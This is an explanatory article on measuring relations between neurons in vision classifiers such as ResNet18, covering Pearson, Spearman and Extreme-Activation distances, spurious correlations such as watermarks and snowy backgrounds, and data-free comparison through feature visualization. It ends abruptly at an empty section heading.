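# Relations between neurons in vision networks: what they reveal about learned structure and spurious correlations

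## What is a relation between neurons, and why look for one?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are set by training on labelled pictures rather than by a programmer. Training doesn't produce a list of what the network has learned, so interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards, usually one neuron at a time. A neuron is a component of the network that produces a single number for each picture, and researchers find out which pictures make that number large.

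Another approach compares neurons with one another. Two neurons may be near-duplicates, or belong to a larger group that responds to the same thing. They may also respond alike for a reason unrelated to the task, such as a watermark that appears on photographs of both brooms and safes.

### The parts of a classifier

ResNet18 is a small, much-studied network with 18 layers of weights. The version discussed here learned from ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, including fish, dog breeds and aircraft carriers. A layer is a set of neurons that do the same kind of computation at the same depth. Each layer receives numbers from earlier layers and passes on its own. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a particular picture. Neurons in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and those in later layers to more complicated features (properties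 of images), such as stripes, fur or snow.

Most of ResNet18's layers are convolutional. They slide small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for each location, called a channel's activation map. To get one number per picture, researchers take the map's average or maximum, and then treat the channel as one neuron. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) note in *DORA*, a paper on comparing neurons within a layer, that this choice depends on the purpose of the analysis and does not change the network.

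The last layer has 1,000 neurons, one for each class. Their activations are the class outputs, or logits: the network's scores before it converts them into probabilities. In ResNet18 the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum,

$$z_c = \sum_{j=1}^{512} w_{c,j}\,h_j + b_c,$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the layer before, $w_{c,j}$ is the weight that connects it to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant.

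To compare neurons, Bykov and colleagues treat each one as the entire computation from the pixels to its activation, a function $f$ from pictures to real numbers. A class output and a neuron in a middle layer are then the same kind of object, and any two can be compared using only a shared set of pictures $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Neuron $i$ gives a list of activations $(f_i(x_1), \dots, f_i(x_N))$. Bykov and colleagues rescale each list to have mean zero and standard deviation one, so that neurons with a wide range of activations do not dominate the others.

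Bykov and colleagues illustrate this with the "Siberian husky" output of ResNet18, whose activations they plotted across ImageNet's validation photographs. The photograph with the highest activation belongs to a different class, "dogsled", and photographs of several dogs score extremely high in general. So do photographs with snowy backgrounds, which they describe as a "potential" spurious correlation. They are right to be cautious, because huskies pull sleds, and a high husky score on a dogsled photograph may be a reasonable response despite the different label. A high score for snow is harder to justify, but a snowy photograph in ImageNet may well contain a husky or a similar animal, and a ranking by activation cannot show whether the output is responding to the snow or the dog.

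### Correlation, representation and reliance

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a class that holds in the training images but is not part of what the class means. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe such a feature as one that encodes the label yet has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data, and they add that deciding which features these are takes domain expertise. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give two examples from ImageNet. Most pictures labeled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most pictures of a tench, a freshwater fish, show the fisherman holding it. Someone who knows what a tench is has to judge that the fisherman is irrelevant, because nothing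 in the pixels marks him as such.

To say that a classifier "has a spurious correlation" between huskies and snow can mean any of three things:

- Correlation in the data: photographs of huskies show snow more often than other photographs do. Anyone can check this by counting, without a network.
- Representation: the activations inside the network carry enough information to tell snowy pictures from the rest.
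- Reliance: the husky score changes when the snow changes and the dog stays the same.

A network can learn to recognise an object and still classify it by its background. Kirichenko and colleagues measured this on Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds on photographs of land or water, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They trained a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, on the standard version, in which 95% of the training pictures pair the bird with its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, was 73.8%. A second network, trained only on pictures with matching backgrounds, scored 38.4%, which is worse than random guessing. When they tested both networks on birds against plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7% and 94% respectively. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached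 95.5%. So even the network with the worst score could recognise the birds almost as well as the data allowed, but it had relied on the background when one was present.

Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in networks that had not first trained on ImageNet. The bird networks had, so their knowledge of birds could have come from there. Kirichenko and colleagues built pictures with an easy image on top (a handwritten 0 or 1) and a harder one below, and trained networks on data where the easy image predicted the label perfectly. The networks scored 0% on the worst group. Yet for two of the three kinds of harder image, a linear classifier reading the activations of the final convolutional layer could still identify the harder image with high accuracy. It failed for small photographs of cars and trucks, the hardest of the three. Poor predictions are therefore weak evidence that a network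 lacks a feature, although it can lack one altogether.

A network can also represent a spurious feature without relying on it. *Complexity Matters* (2024) followed networks through training and found that, where the spurious correlation was strong, the spurious feature could still be decoded after extended training. Retraining only the last layer helped because it lowered reliance on the part of the network that carried that feature. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports a similar result for a training method that minimises error on the group of pictures where error is highest. Most of the method's benefit came from better weighting of features in the last layer, with little change in how well the network represented the relevant ones. A neuron that responds to snow may therefore do no harm. Finding one shows that the network represents snow, but a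 separate test is needed to show whether the network relies on it.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) applied a demanding test to ImageNet classifiers. They showed that the spurious feature was enough to trigger the prediction of the class even without the object. For the husky output, the equivalent would be an empty snowfield that the network labels "Siberian husky".

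### Functional, structural and semantic relations

Two neurons are functionally related when they respond similarly to the same images. Bykov and colleagues compared the husky output with the outputs for four classes that look less and less like a husky: Alaskan malamute, Samoyed, tiger cat and aircraft carrier. They used the Extreme-Activation distance, which is based on how two neurons respond to each other's top-activating images. By this measure, the husky output was almost the same as the malamute output and unrelated to the aircraft carrier output. They picked the four classes by hand, so the comparison illustrates the idea but does not test it.

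A structural relation between neurons is a connection through the network's weights. The husky and dogsled outputs are in the same layer, so no weight connects them, but both are weighted sums of the same 512 neurons' activations. If one of those neurons responds to snow and has a large positive weight to both outputs, snow would raise both scores, and the weights would explain why the outputs respond alike. Structure is also more directly relevant to reliance than similarity is, because an earlier neuron can affect a later one only through the connections between them.

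Semantic relations hold between concepts, so one can look them up without running the network. The usual source is WordNet, a database that arranges English word meanings in a hierarchy from general to specific. Husky and malamute are close together in WordNet because both are breeds of dog, while dogsled is a vehicle and is far from both. Semantic relations can be used to compare neurons only when each neuron has a known concept, as class outputs do. Someone must first assign a concept to a neuron inside the network, and a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated features, has no single concept to assign.

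Functional and semantic closeness usually go together because things with similar meanings tend to look alike and classifiers exploit the resemblance, as Bykov, Kopf and Höhne (2023) point out in *Finding Spurious Correlations with Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis*. Exceptions are therefore worth examining. The "broom" and "safe" outputs of ResNet18 both respond strongly to certain photographs, although brooms and safes have little in common in looks or meaning. Bykov and colleagues inspected those photographs and found that the only feature they shared was a watermark. The husky output's strong response to dogsleds is also an exception, but its explanation is largely benign. Researchers can use a mismatch between function and meaning to decide which images to inspect, but they still have to inspect them to find the cause.

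### What explanations of single predictions miss

The more familiar way to catch a spurious feature is to explain individual predictions, most often with a heat map of the pixels that influenced the score. Adebayo and colleagues cite a success for one such method, which showed that a classifier was identifying wolves by the snow behind them. But they suspected that such successes depended on people already having an idea of what was wrong, so they designed a study to test this.

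They took three tasks (estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart) and planted a signal in the training pictures of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the model had assigned to another class and counted how often the prediction switched to the planted class. They called a model spurious if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if they switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. They then applied three types of explanation to both kinds of model: heat maps, scores for how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, and rankings of the training pictures that most influenced a prediction.

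Heat maps revealed the tag when the experimenters knew what to look for. On the bone-age task, their similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. For the blurred background, it was between 0.13 and 0.21. The heat maps also tended to produce false alarms by highlighting the tag in normal models that didn't use it.

For the case where the spurious signal is unknown, Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps from spurious and normal models on clean pictures. They conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the tag. But for three of the four heat-map methods, the similarity between the two models' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, roughly the range they call weak, so the maps did differ. However, a person checking one model has no normal version to compare it with.

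A second part of the study, with 200 participants, therefore carries more weight. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and the experimenters warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. The median ratings were:

| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
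|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores made people a little uneasy about the spurious model, but no type of explanation led them to reject it. With a warning, only concept scores led people to reject it, and these require the user to name the suspect concept first.

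Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the similarity measures were hard to interpret and could not be compared across types of explanation. They replaced the human judge with a second classifier that predicted, from an explanation alone, whether it came from a spurious model. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple drawn shapes and held out 30 of each for testing. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations evidently contain traces of the spurious signal, often in a form that people cannot see. But unlike any human auditor, the classifier had been trained on labelled explanations from many models with the same defect.

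Comparing neurons uses the other neurons in the same network as the reference. ResNet18's 1,000 class outputs form 499,500 pairs, and a computer can rank all of them by how similarly the two outputs respond, without anyone first suspecting watermarks. To find the broom–safe problem with heat maps, an auditor would have to open a photograph that happened to carry the watermark, make a heat map for the right class, and notice which area it highlighted. Comparing the two outputs picks out the watermarked photographs, because those are the ones both outputs respond to.

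Comparing neurons can also fail to expose a spurious correlation. If a hospital tag affects only one class, there is no second output to pair with that class's output. A background blur could link two classes without anyone noticing the blur in the pictures. Adebayo and colleagues did not test any method that compares neurons, so their result is a reason to try something other than explaining single predictions, but it doesn't show whether comparing neurons works better.

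*Explaining Representations In Deep Neural Networks* (Bykov, 2026), the doctoral thesis that brings together the work on neuron comparison, begins with relationships among neurons to uncover "structural patterns" (the organisation of what a network has learned, rather than its weights) and spurious correlations. It then introduces a method that labels neurons in ordinary words. Finally, it breaks a model's decisions down into sparse combinations of concepts to show which features the model uses to classify a picture. Comparing neurons can reveal that two of them share something, while the later steps address what they share and whether the decision depends on it.

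## How do you measure whether two neurons respond alike?

A functional distance reduces two neurons' lists of activations to one number, which is small if the neurons respond alike. There are several ways to compute it, and they can give very different results for the same pair. For example, two neurons may respond alike on one picture in a hundred and have nothing in common on the rest, or they may respond somewhat alike across half the dataset but differ completely on the pictures that activate them most.

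### Distances that use every picture

In *DORA*, Bykov and colleagues describe three standard distances before adding their own. All three start from the standardised (rescaled) lists of activations, where $a_{i,t}$ is the standardised activation of neuron $i$ on picture $t$ out of $N$.

The Minkowski distance adds up the gaps between the two lists:

$$d_M(i,j) = \left(\sum_{t=1}^{N} |a_{i,t}-a_{j,t}|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

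The exponent $p$ sets how much large differences count relative to small ones. Suppose two neurons' responses differ by 1 unit on each of four pictures, while another two neurons' responses differ by 4 units on one picture and agree on the other three. With $p=1$, both pairs are at distance 4. With $p=2$, the distances are 2 and 4, so the single large difference counts more than the four small ones.

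The Pearson distance is based on the ordinary correlation coefficient $\rho$, which for standardised lists is just an average of products:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N} a_{i,t}\,a_{j,t}, \qquad d_P(i,j) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_{ij}}{2}}$$

If one neuron's activations are an exact copy of the other's, up to scale, $\rho$ is 1 and the distance is 0. Unrelated neurons have $\rho$ near 0 and a distance of about 0.71, and perfectly opposed ones have a distance of 1. Each picture contributes the product of the two neurons' deviations from their averages, so pictures on which both deviations are large strongly affect the correlation. In a set of 1,000 pictures, one picture on which both neurons reach 10 standard deviations adds 0.1 to the correlation. This sensitivity to outliers, usually considered a nuisance in statistics, may be useful here because the outliers could be the pictures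 that carry a watermark.

With $p=2$, the Minkowski distance on standardised activations is the Pearson distance multiplied by $2\sqrt{N-1}$, so the two distances always rank pairs of neurons in the same order. Bykov and colleagues therefore used $p=1$ in their comparisons, although $p=2$ had performed slightly better when they tuned $p$.

The Spearman distance has the same form as the Pearson distance but uses ranks. One sorts the pictures by each neuron's activation, replaces each activation with its position in that order, and computes the correlation. The result depends only on how similarly the two neurons' activations order the pictures, which makes it robust to outliers. An activation of 10 standard deviations counts no more than one of 4 if each is the highest in its list. The Spearman distance also detects relations that are consistent but curved, as when one neuron's activation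 grows with the square of another's.

### The Extreme-Activation distance

The Extreme-Activation (EA) distance between two neurons $i$ and $j$ uses only each neuron's top-activating images from the dataset. It is calculated as follows.

1. Split the dataset into $n$ separate blocks of $d$ pictures. For the husky comparison, Bykov and colleagues used 100 blocks of 500, which exhausts ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs.
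2. In each block, find the picture with the highest activation for neuron $i$. This gives $n$ top images for neuron $i$. Do the same for neuron $j$.
3. Average both neurons' standardised activations over neuron $i$'s top images, and put the two averages in a vector $r_{ij}$. Average both again over neuron $j$'s top images to get a second vector, $r_{ji}$. In both vectors, the first number belongs to neuron $i$ and the second to neuron $j$.
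4. Convert the angle between the vectors into a distance:

$$d_{EA}(i,j) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\cos(r_{ij},\,r_{ji})}{2}}$$

Suppose that on neuron $i$'s top images, neuron $i$ averages 4 and neuron $j$ averages 3, and that on neuron $j$'s top images the averages are 2.5 and 3.5. The vectors are $(4, 3)$ and $(2.5, 3.5)$, with lengths 5 and 4.30. The cosine of the angle between them is

$$\frac{4 \times 2.5 + 3 \times 3.5}{5 \times 4.30} = \frac{20.5}{21.5} \approx 0.953,$$

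and the distance is $\sqrt{0.047/2} \approx 0.15$. If each neuron were indifferent to the other's top images, the vectors might be $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 3.5)$. These are perpendicular, so the cosine is 0 and the distance is $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. Distances above 0.71 mean that one neuron's top images push the other below its average.

The third step standardises responses because some neurons respond strongly to every picture, including the other neuron's top images. Without standardising, the two neurons would look related even if they weren't. Once each neuron's average is subtracted, a value of zero means the neuron responds no more than usual.

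Pictures are chosen from blocks because a single top image can mislead. The husky output's top photograph shows a dogsled, so someone who looked only at that photograph might conclude that the output responds to sleds. Taking the picture with the highest activation from each of many blocks gives a sample of strong responses. Larger blocks usually give stronger responses, since the top picture out of 5,000 will usually have a higher activation than the top picture out of 50.

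Top images are also few enough for a person to look at, which is the method's main practical attraction. Bykov and colleagues show this with ResNet18's "zebra" and "lionfish" outputs, which have nearly parallel vectors. For each output, they took the top image from each of ten blocks of 10,000, which gave them 20 pictures to inspect. Each output responded strongly to the other's ten. The pictures showed black-and-white stripes, which are part of what both animals look like, so the correlation is hardly spurious. Pearson correlation also allows some inspection. It is an average over pictures, so one could sort the pictures by the product $a_{i,t}\,a_{j,t}$ and look at those that contribute most, but EA distance makes this kind of inspection part of the procedure.

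### Mixed neurons and the layer-wise variant

Averaging over top images hides differences among them. Imagine a polysemantic neuron that responds equally to cats and cars, and another neuron that responds only to cats. Each has an activation of 4 on pictures it responds to and 0 on all others. On the cat neuron's top images, both neurons average 4. On the polysemantic neuron's top images, half of which show cars, the cat neuron averages only 2. The vectors are $(4, 4)$ and $(2, 4)$, and the distance is 0.16, almost the same as in the worked example, even though the cat neuron does not respond to half of the polysemantic neuron's top images. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that a wide spread in the responses should reveal such a neuron.

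The car neuron is also 0.16 from the mixed neuron, while the cat and car neurons are 0.71 apart. This can't happen with distances on a map, where a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. Methods that draw maps or form clusters from a table of distances often assume that such shortcuts don't exist.

The layer-wise variant of EA distance avoids them. It records how all $k$ neurons in the layer respond to neuron $i$'s top images, instead of only two, which gives each neuron a vector of $k$ averages. The distance between two neurons again comes from the angle between their vectors. If the cat, mixed and car neurons (in that order) made up a whole layer, their vectors would be $(4, 4, 0)$, $(2, 4, 2)$ and $(0, 4, 4)$. The mixed neuron would be 0.26 from each of the others, and the cat and car neurons would be 0.50 apart.

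The cat and car neurons are now closer than 0.71 because their top images activate the same third neuron, even though neither responds to the other's images. In ResNet18's output layer, each vector has 1,000 entries. Pictures of huskies and pictures of Samoyeds both raise the scores for many other dogs, which is part of why the husky and Samoyed outputs end up close. This is useful for grouping neurons by general topic, but the pairwise version is a more direct way to check whether two particular outputs share a watermark.

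### Rare features and widespread ones

A made-up example shows how much the measures can differ. Two neurons start with independent random activations, each with a standard deviation of 1. Then 1% of the pictures are given a watermark that adds 4 units to both activations.

The watermark adds $16 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.158$ to the variance of each neuron and the same amount to their covariance. The Pearson correlation is therefore only $0.158/1.158 \approx 0.14$, because 99% of the pictures have no watermark. The distance is 0.66, close to the 0.71 of unrelated neurons.

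Suppose EA distance is computed with blocks of 500 images. Each block contains about five watermarked images, and one of them is almost always a neuron's top image, since the highest activation among the other 495 is typically only about 3 units. A neuron's activation on its own top image is about 5.1, because this is the watermarked image on which its random part happens to be high. The other neuron's random part is independent, so its activation on the same image is about 3.9 on average. After standardising, the vectors are roughly $(4.7, 3.6)$ and $(3.6, 4.7)$, and the distance is about 0.13, so the two neurons are close by this measure.

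It is just as easy to construct a case where EA distance is misleading. Suppose each of two neurons responds to a different object, gaining 6 units on the 1% of pictures that are close-ups of that object. The two objects never appear together, and the close-ups show no sky. Half of the remaining pictures show sky, which adds 1 unit to both neurons. The neurons therefore share a weak response to nearly half the dataset, but each one's top images are close-ups of its own object. Because those close-ups contain no sky, the other neuron's activation on them is slightly below its average, and the EA distance is about 0.76.

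| | Shared watermark on 1% of pictures | Shared sky on about half of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Pearson distance | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Spearman distance | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| EA distance | 0.13 | 0.76 |

Pearson distance is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of relation. Spearman distance barely changes with the watermark, because a picture moved to the top of both rankings is still only one among many. EA distance has a clear advantage for spurious features that are rare and strong, such as watermarks and hospital tags. Backgrounds are a harder case, because a snowfield may appear in many pictures and raise two class outputs only slightly, while the objects themselves dominate the top images for both.

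The advantage also depends on block size. With blocks of 50 pictures in the watermark example, about 60% of the blocks contain no watermarked picture, and the EA distance rises to about 0.3. An auditor looking for a feature that appears on one picture in a thousand would need blocks of several thousand. An auditor with no particular feature in mind can't know in advance how rare it is, so it would make sense to try several sizes.

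### Evidence from moderate activations

Bykov and colleagues concede that describing a neuron by its top images may be an oversimplification, because it leaves out features that activate the neuron moderately or suppress it. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) later found such omissions in a trained network, in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*. They trained a small classifier to tell white squares, ovals and hearts apart on a black background, and biased the training pictures so that squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the version they examined most closely, the shape could be identified from its position in about 60% of the training pictures.

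They then ranked pictures by the activation of the "square" output. The top six were all large squares, and their positions didn't reveal the bias. They also drew six pictures at random from around the point in the ranking where the output changes sign. Three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. So another shape on the left could get the same middling "square" score as a real square elsewhere.

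This makes sense if the output adds up evidence. The shape of a large, clear square provides so much evidence that its position makes little difference to whether it ranks at the top. Position matters more when the evidence from shape is weak. Accuracy would not have revealed the bias either, because the classifier trained with this level of bias did somewhat better on unbiased test pictures than one trained without it. O'Mahony and colleagues report the same pattern in the top and middle images at levels of bias that did reduce accuracy.

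The demonstration rests on a few pictures from a toy dataset, and the experimenters knew what to look for. Middle images are also harder to interpret than top ones, because in real datasets they include mislabelled and odd pictures as well as counterexamples to a spurious pattern. O'Mahony and colleagues use that mixture in a retraining method. They group pictures with a class score near zero by their activations in the layer before the output, then use the groups to find pictures that break the spurious pattern. But they looked at one output at a time. For a comparison of two neurons, their result means that a large EA distance doesn't rule out a shared response to position or background. A Pearson or Spearman distance is worth computing as well, since a pair that is close by one of these but far apart by EA distance may share something that its top images don't show.

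### Agreement with human categories

To test how functional distances behave on real networks rather than made-up examples, Bykov and colleagues compared the functional distances between class outputs with the semantic distances between the classes. They used eight ImageNet classifiers and eight trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny pictures in 100 classes. Three of the four semantic distances came from the WordNet hierarchy, including the Wu–Palmer distance, which accounts for how specific the two concepts' nearest shared category is. The fourth came from Word2Vec, a program that learns from text which words occur in similar contexts and represents each word as a list of numbers.

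An ImageNet classifier gives a 1,000-by-1,000 table of functional distances, and WordNet gives a table of semantic distances with the same layout. The Mantel test measures the correlation between corresponding entries. Ordinary significance tests would be misleading here, because each class appears in 999 pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent. The Mantel test gets around this by shuffling the class names in one table many times and checking how often a shuffled table gives a correlation as high as the real one. All the correlations that Bykov and colleagues report were significant at $p<0.001$. These are the averages over the four semantic distances and eight networks:

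| Functional distance | ImageNet classifiers | CIFAR-100 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Minkowski, $p=1$ | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Pearson | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Spearman | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| EA, pairwise | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| EA, layer-wise | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The pairwise EA distance did only slightly better than Pearson overall. On ImageNet it did slightly worse for ResNet18 and AlexNet and equally well for a vision transformer (a non-convolutional network). Most of its advantage on ImageNet comes from three other networks, and on CIFAR-100 the difference was only 0.01 for six of the eight networks. The result shows that, by this standard, a measure using 50 top images per output does at least as well overall as one that uses every image.

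The layer-wise distance beat Pearson on all sixteen networks, by between 0.02 and 0.15. Unlike Pearson, it uses top images and describes each output by the responses of the whole layer. The pairwise version uses the same top images and gains little, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the rest of the layer. But it's unclear which change helped without also testing a layer-wise version of Pearson, which would compare two outputs' lists of correlations with all the others.

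The tuning also slightly favours EA distance. Bykov and colleagues chose the number and size of the blocks to agree best with the same four semantic distances, using ResNet18 on ImageNet, whereas Pearson and Spearman have no settings to tune. The effect can't have been large, because ResNet18 is one of the two networks on which pairwise EA did worse than Pearson. They also used blocks of 200 for the comparison, even though blocks of 50 had agreed best.

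A more basic problem is that an auditor only partly wants a measure to agree with WordNet. The broom and safe outputs are close because of a watermark, but a measure that correctly places them close together scores lower because WordNet places them far apart. Such pairs are so rare among the 499,500 that they hardly affect the correlation either way. The test can therefore show that a measure gives sensible results for ordinary pairs, such as huskies and malamutes, but not that it is good at finding the odd ones. Settings tuned for agreement may even be poor for finding odd pairs, since blocks of 50 were too small in the watermark example. Bykov and colleagues themselves warn against making agreement with human categories the final goal, because a network can classify pictures differently from people without relying on anything spurious.

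### Tests since 2025

The most thorough recent test of similarity measures addresses a related problem, how to score the fit between a verbal description and a neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 such scores. A description such as "dog" becomes a list with a 1 for each picture that shows a dog and a 0 for the rest, and the score compares that list with the neuron's activations. The calculation is much like comparing two neurons, except that one of the lists contains only zeros and ones.

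Oikarinen and colleagues reasoned that a usable score should fall when the description gets worse. In one check, they deleted half of the 1s at random, which makes the description too narrow. In the other, they added random 1s until there were twice as many, which makes it too broad. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in both checks, on real networks and in simulations. Pearson correlation was one of only five scores to pass. On real networks it fell for over 99% of neurons in each check, whereas Spearman correlation fell for only 64% and 49%. In a separate test on neurons whose correct description was known, Pearson came first and Spearman last. They attributed Spearman's failure to the large majority of pictures that neither show the concept nor activate the neuron, which largely determine the ranking. The same problem affected the watermark example, where the Spearman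 correlation was 0.03.

Scores based on a neuron's top images also did badly. If the score depends only on whether those images fit the description, "animal" gets a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to pets, since every pet is an animal. This score never dropped when the description became too broad. Mixing the top images with an equal number of random ones did not fix this, even with Pearson correlation.

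EA distance was not among the 18 scores. It is partly protected against confusing a specific neuron with a more general one because it checks both directions. A pet neuron's top images would strongly activate an animal neuron, but the animal neuron's top images would include bears and flamingos. The pet neuron would not respond to those, so the distance would increase. This protection fails if the animal neuron responds most strongly to dogs. Both sets of top images would then show pets, and the two neurons would seem nearly identical even though the animal neuron also responds to every other animal.

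*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) passes each neuron's top images through a second, general-purpose vision model such as CLIP, which was trained on pictures with captions, and averages the outputs into one vector per neuron. The angle between two vectors measures how similar the neurons are, without using their responses to each other's images. This makes it possible to compare neurons from different layers or even different networks. The measure also agrees well with human judgement. When people saw three groups of images and had to pick the odd one out, they were right 85.6% of the time, while the vectors were right over 97% of the time. The participants were paid online workers with a reason to hurry, so the comparison may be unfair to people.

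However, this measures whether CLIP represents the two neurons' top images as similar. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* itself points out that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish are similar in meaning but may be quite different features for a network that has to tell the animals apart. EA distance would separate two such neurons if neither responded to the other's images. In ResNet18, the zebra and lionfish outputs did respond to each other's images, and establishing this required the classifier's own activations.

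Researchers still commonly use Pearson correlation to compare neurons, including across networks. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses it to match neurons between two vision models or two language models, and correlates their activations at every location in the picture, so it doesn't have to reduce each activation map to one number. How a map is reduced can matter a great deal for a small watermark. If a channel outputs 4.9 at one of 49 locations and 0 elsewhere, its maximum is 4.9 but its average is only 0.1. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) suggests correlation as an alternative to regression (predicting one network's concepts from the other's) that takes less computation, but warns that the method used to extract the concepts can distort the correlation.

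The choice of pictures can also affect these measurements. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) notes that Pearson correlation depends on the evaluation data and gives equal weight to every example, including those on which neither feature is active. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that small changes to the weights can shift statistics such as a neuron's average activation or how often it is active, especially when many pictures bring the neuron close to its activation threshold.

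Both measures depend strongly on the data. For the two neurons with the shared watermark, the Pearson correlation is 0.02 when 0.1% of the pictures carry the watermark, 0.14 at 1% and 0.59 at 10%, although the neurons themselves haven't changed. With blocks of 500, the EA distance falls from about 0.4 to 0.13, then rises to 0.23. It rises because at 10% a block holds about 50 watermarked pictures, and which of them activates a neuron most depends more on the random part of that neuron's response, which the other neuron doesn't share. An auditor who measures a small distance on one collection of photographs therefore can't assume it will be small on another, and a cut-off for "close" that works on ImageNet's validation set has to be reset for hospital X-rays.

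## Can neurons be compared without the training images?

Every distance described so far requires a set of images, and it can show that neurons respond to the same thing only if that thing appears in the set. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, the ImageNet validation images are a reasonable choice. But many models have training images that are private or too numerous to search practically, so an auditor has to use other images.

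Bykov and colleagues examine a neuron in CLIP ResNet50, whose training set is undisclosed but much larger than ImageNet. The neuron, number 744 in the last convolutional layer, seems to respond to Star Wars. ImageNet has no Star Wars pictures, so the neuron's top ImageNet photographs show other things, and anyone who relied on them would misidentify the feature. A synthetic image, which a program generates to make the neuron respond strongly, does show Star Wars imagery. Text generated by a similar procedure supports the same reading.

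This is a single neuron chosen to make a point, but the same gap in the data would distort a distance with no sign that anything was wrong. The Extreme-Activation (EA) distance compares how two neurons respond to each other's top images. Some picture in every block of 500 has the highest activation, even if that activation is low, and the EA distance would use it anyway. If those pictures happened to show helmets, the Star Wars neuron might end up close to a helmet neuron.

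### Generating an image for a neuron

Feature visualization is the usual way to make a synthetic image. Bykov and colleagues use the version that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert introduced in 2017.

1. Start with random noise. Store it as a list of frequencies $\theta$, which are the strengths of the waves that add up to a picture, from broad gradients to fine grain.
2. Convert the frequencies into pixels with an inverse Fourier transform, $F^{-1}$.
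3. Shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly at random. Call this transformation $T$.
4. Run the picture through the network and calculate how a small change in each frequency would affect the activation $f_i$ of the chosen neuron.
5. Change all the frequencies a little in the direction that raises the activation, then go back to step 2:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{\partial f_i\big(T(F^{-1}(\theta))\big)}{\partial \theta}$$

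The constant $\eta$ sets the size of each step, and a typical run takes about 500 steps. According to *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), this kind of search is generally expected to find only a local maximum, a picture that no small change would improve. Different starting noise can therefore lead to different pictures for the same neuron.

The frequencies and random transformations are used to control noise. Maximising the response alone often produces fine-grained artifacts like those in adversarial examples (pictures with small, deliberate changes that fool a classifier), according to *Probing the Probes* (2025). The random transformations favour sturdier patterns, such as stripes or eyes, because a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions no longer produces a strong response when the picture shifts by a few pixels.

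### EA distance from synthetic images

The name DORA, short for "data-agnostic representation analysis", refers to this part of the method. Bykov and colleagues generate several synthetic images for each neuron, starting from different noise, and use them in place of the top photographs. The rest of the calculation is almost the same. The number of optimisation steps plays the role of block size, since more steps usually give stronger responses.

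The only other change is that the activations are raw, because standardising them requires each neuron's mean and standard deviation over a collection of pictures, which is missing here. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that the distance therefore depends on each neuron's baseline. Suppose two unrelated neurons have the standardised vectors $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 3.5)$, which are 0.71 apart. If each neuron also has an average activation of 4 that is not subtracted, the vectors become $(8, 4)$ and $(4, 7.5)$, and the distance drops to 0.30 only because both neurons are always fairly active.

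The distance also depends on the scale of each neuron's activations. In the earlier worked example, with vectors $(4, 3)$ and $(2.5, 3.5)$, multiplying the first neuron's activations by ten would reduce the distance from 0.15 to 0.03. Many layers output only zeros and positive numbers, so distances computed from their raw activations never exceed 0.71 and can't show that one neuron's images suppress the other.

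The baseline may distort the distance less in practice than in the example, because synthetic images usually activate neurons far more strongly than photographs do, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues observed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). If the responses in the example were ten times as strong and the baseline stayed at 4, the distance would be 0.64, much closer to the correct 0.71. An auditor who has some photographs, even unsuitable ones, could also use them to estimate each neuron's baseline and scale, but the method would then depend on data again.

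### Agreement with distances from photographs

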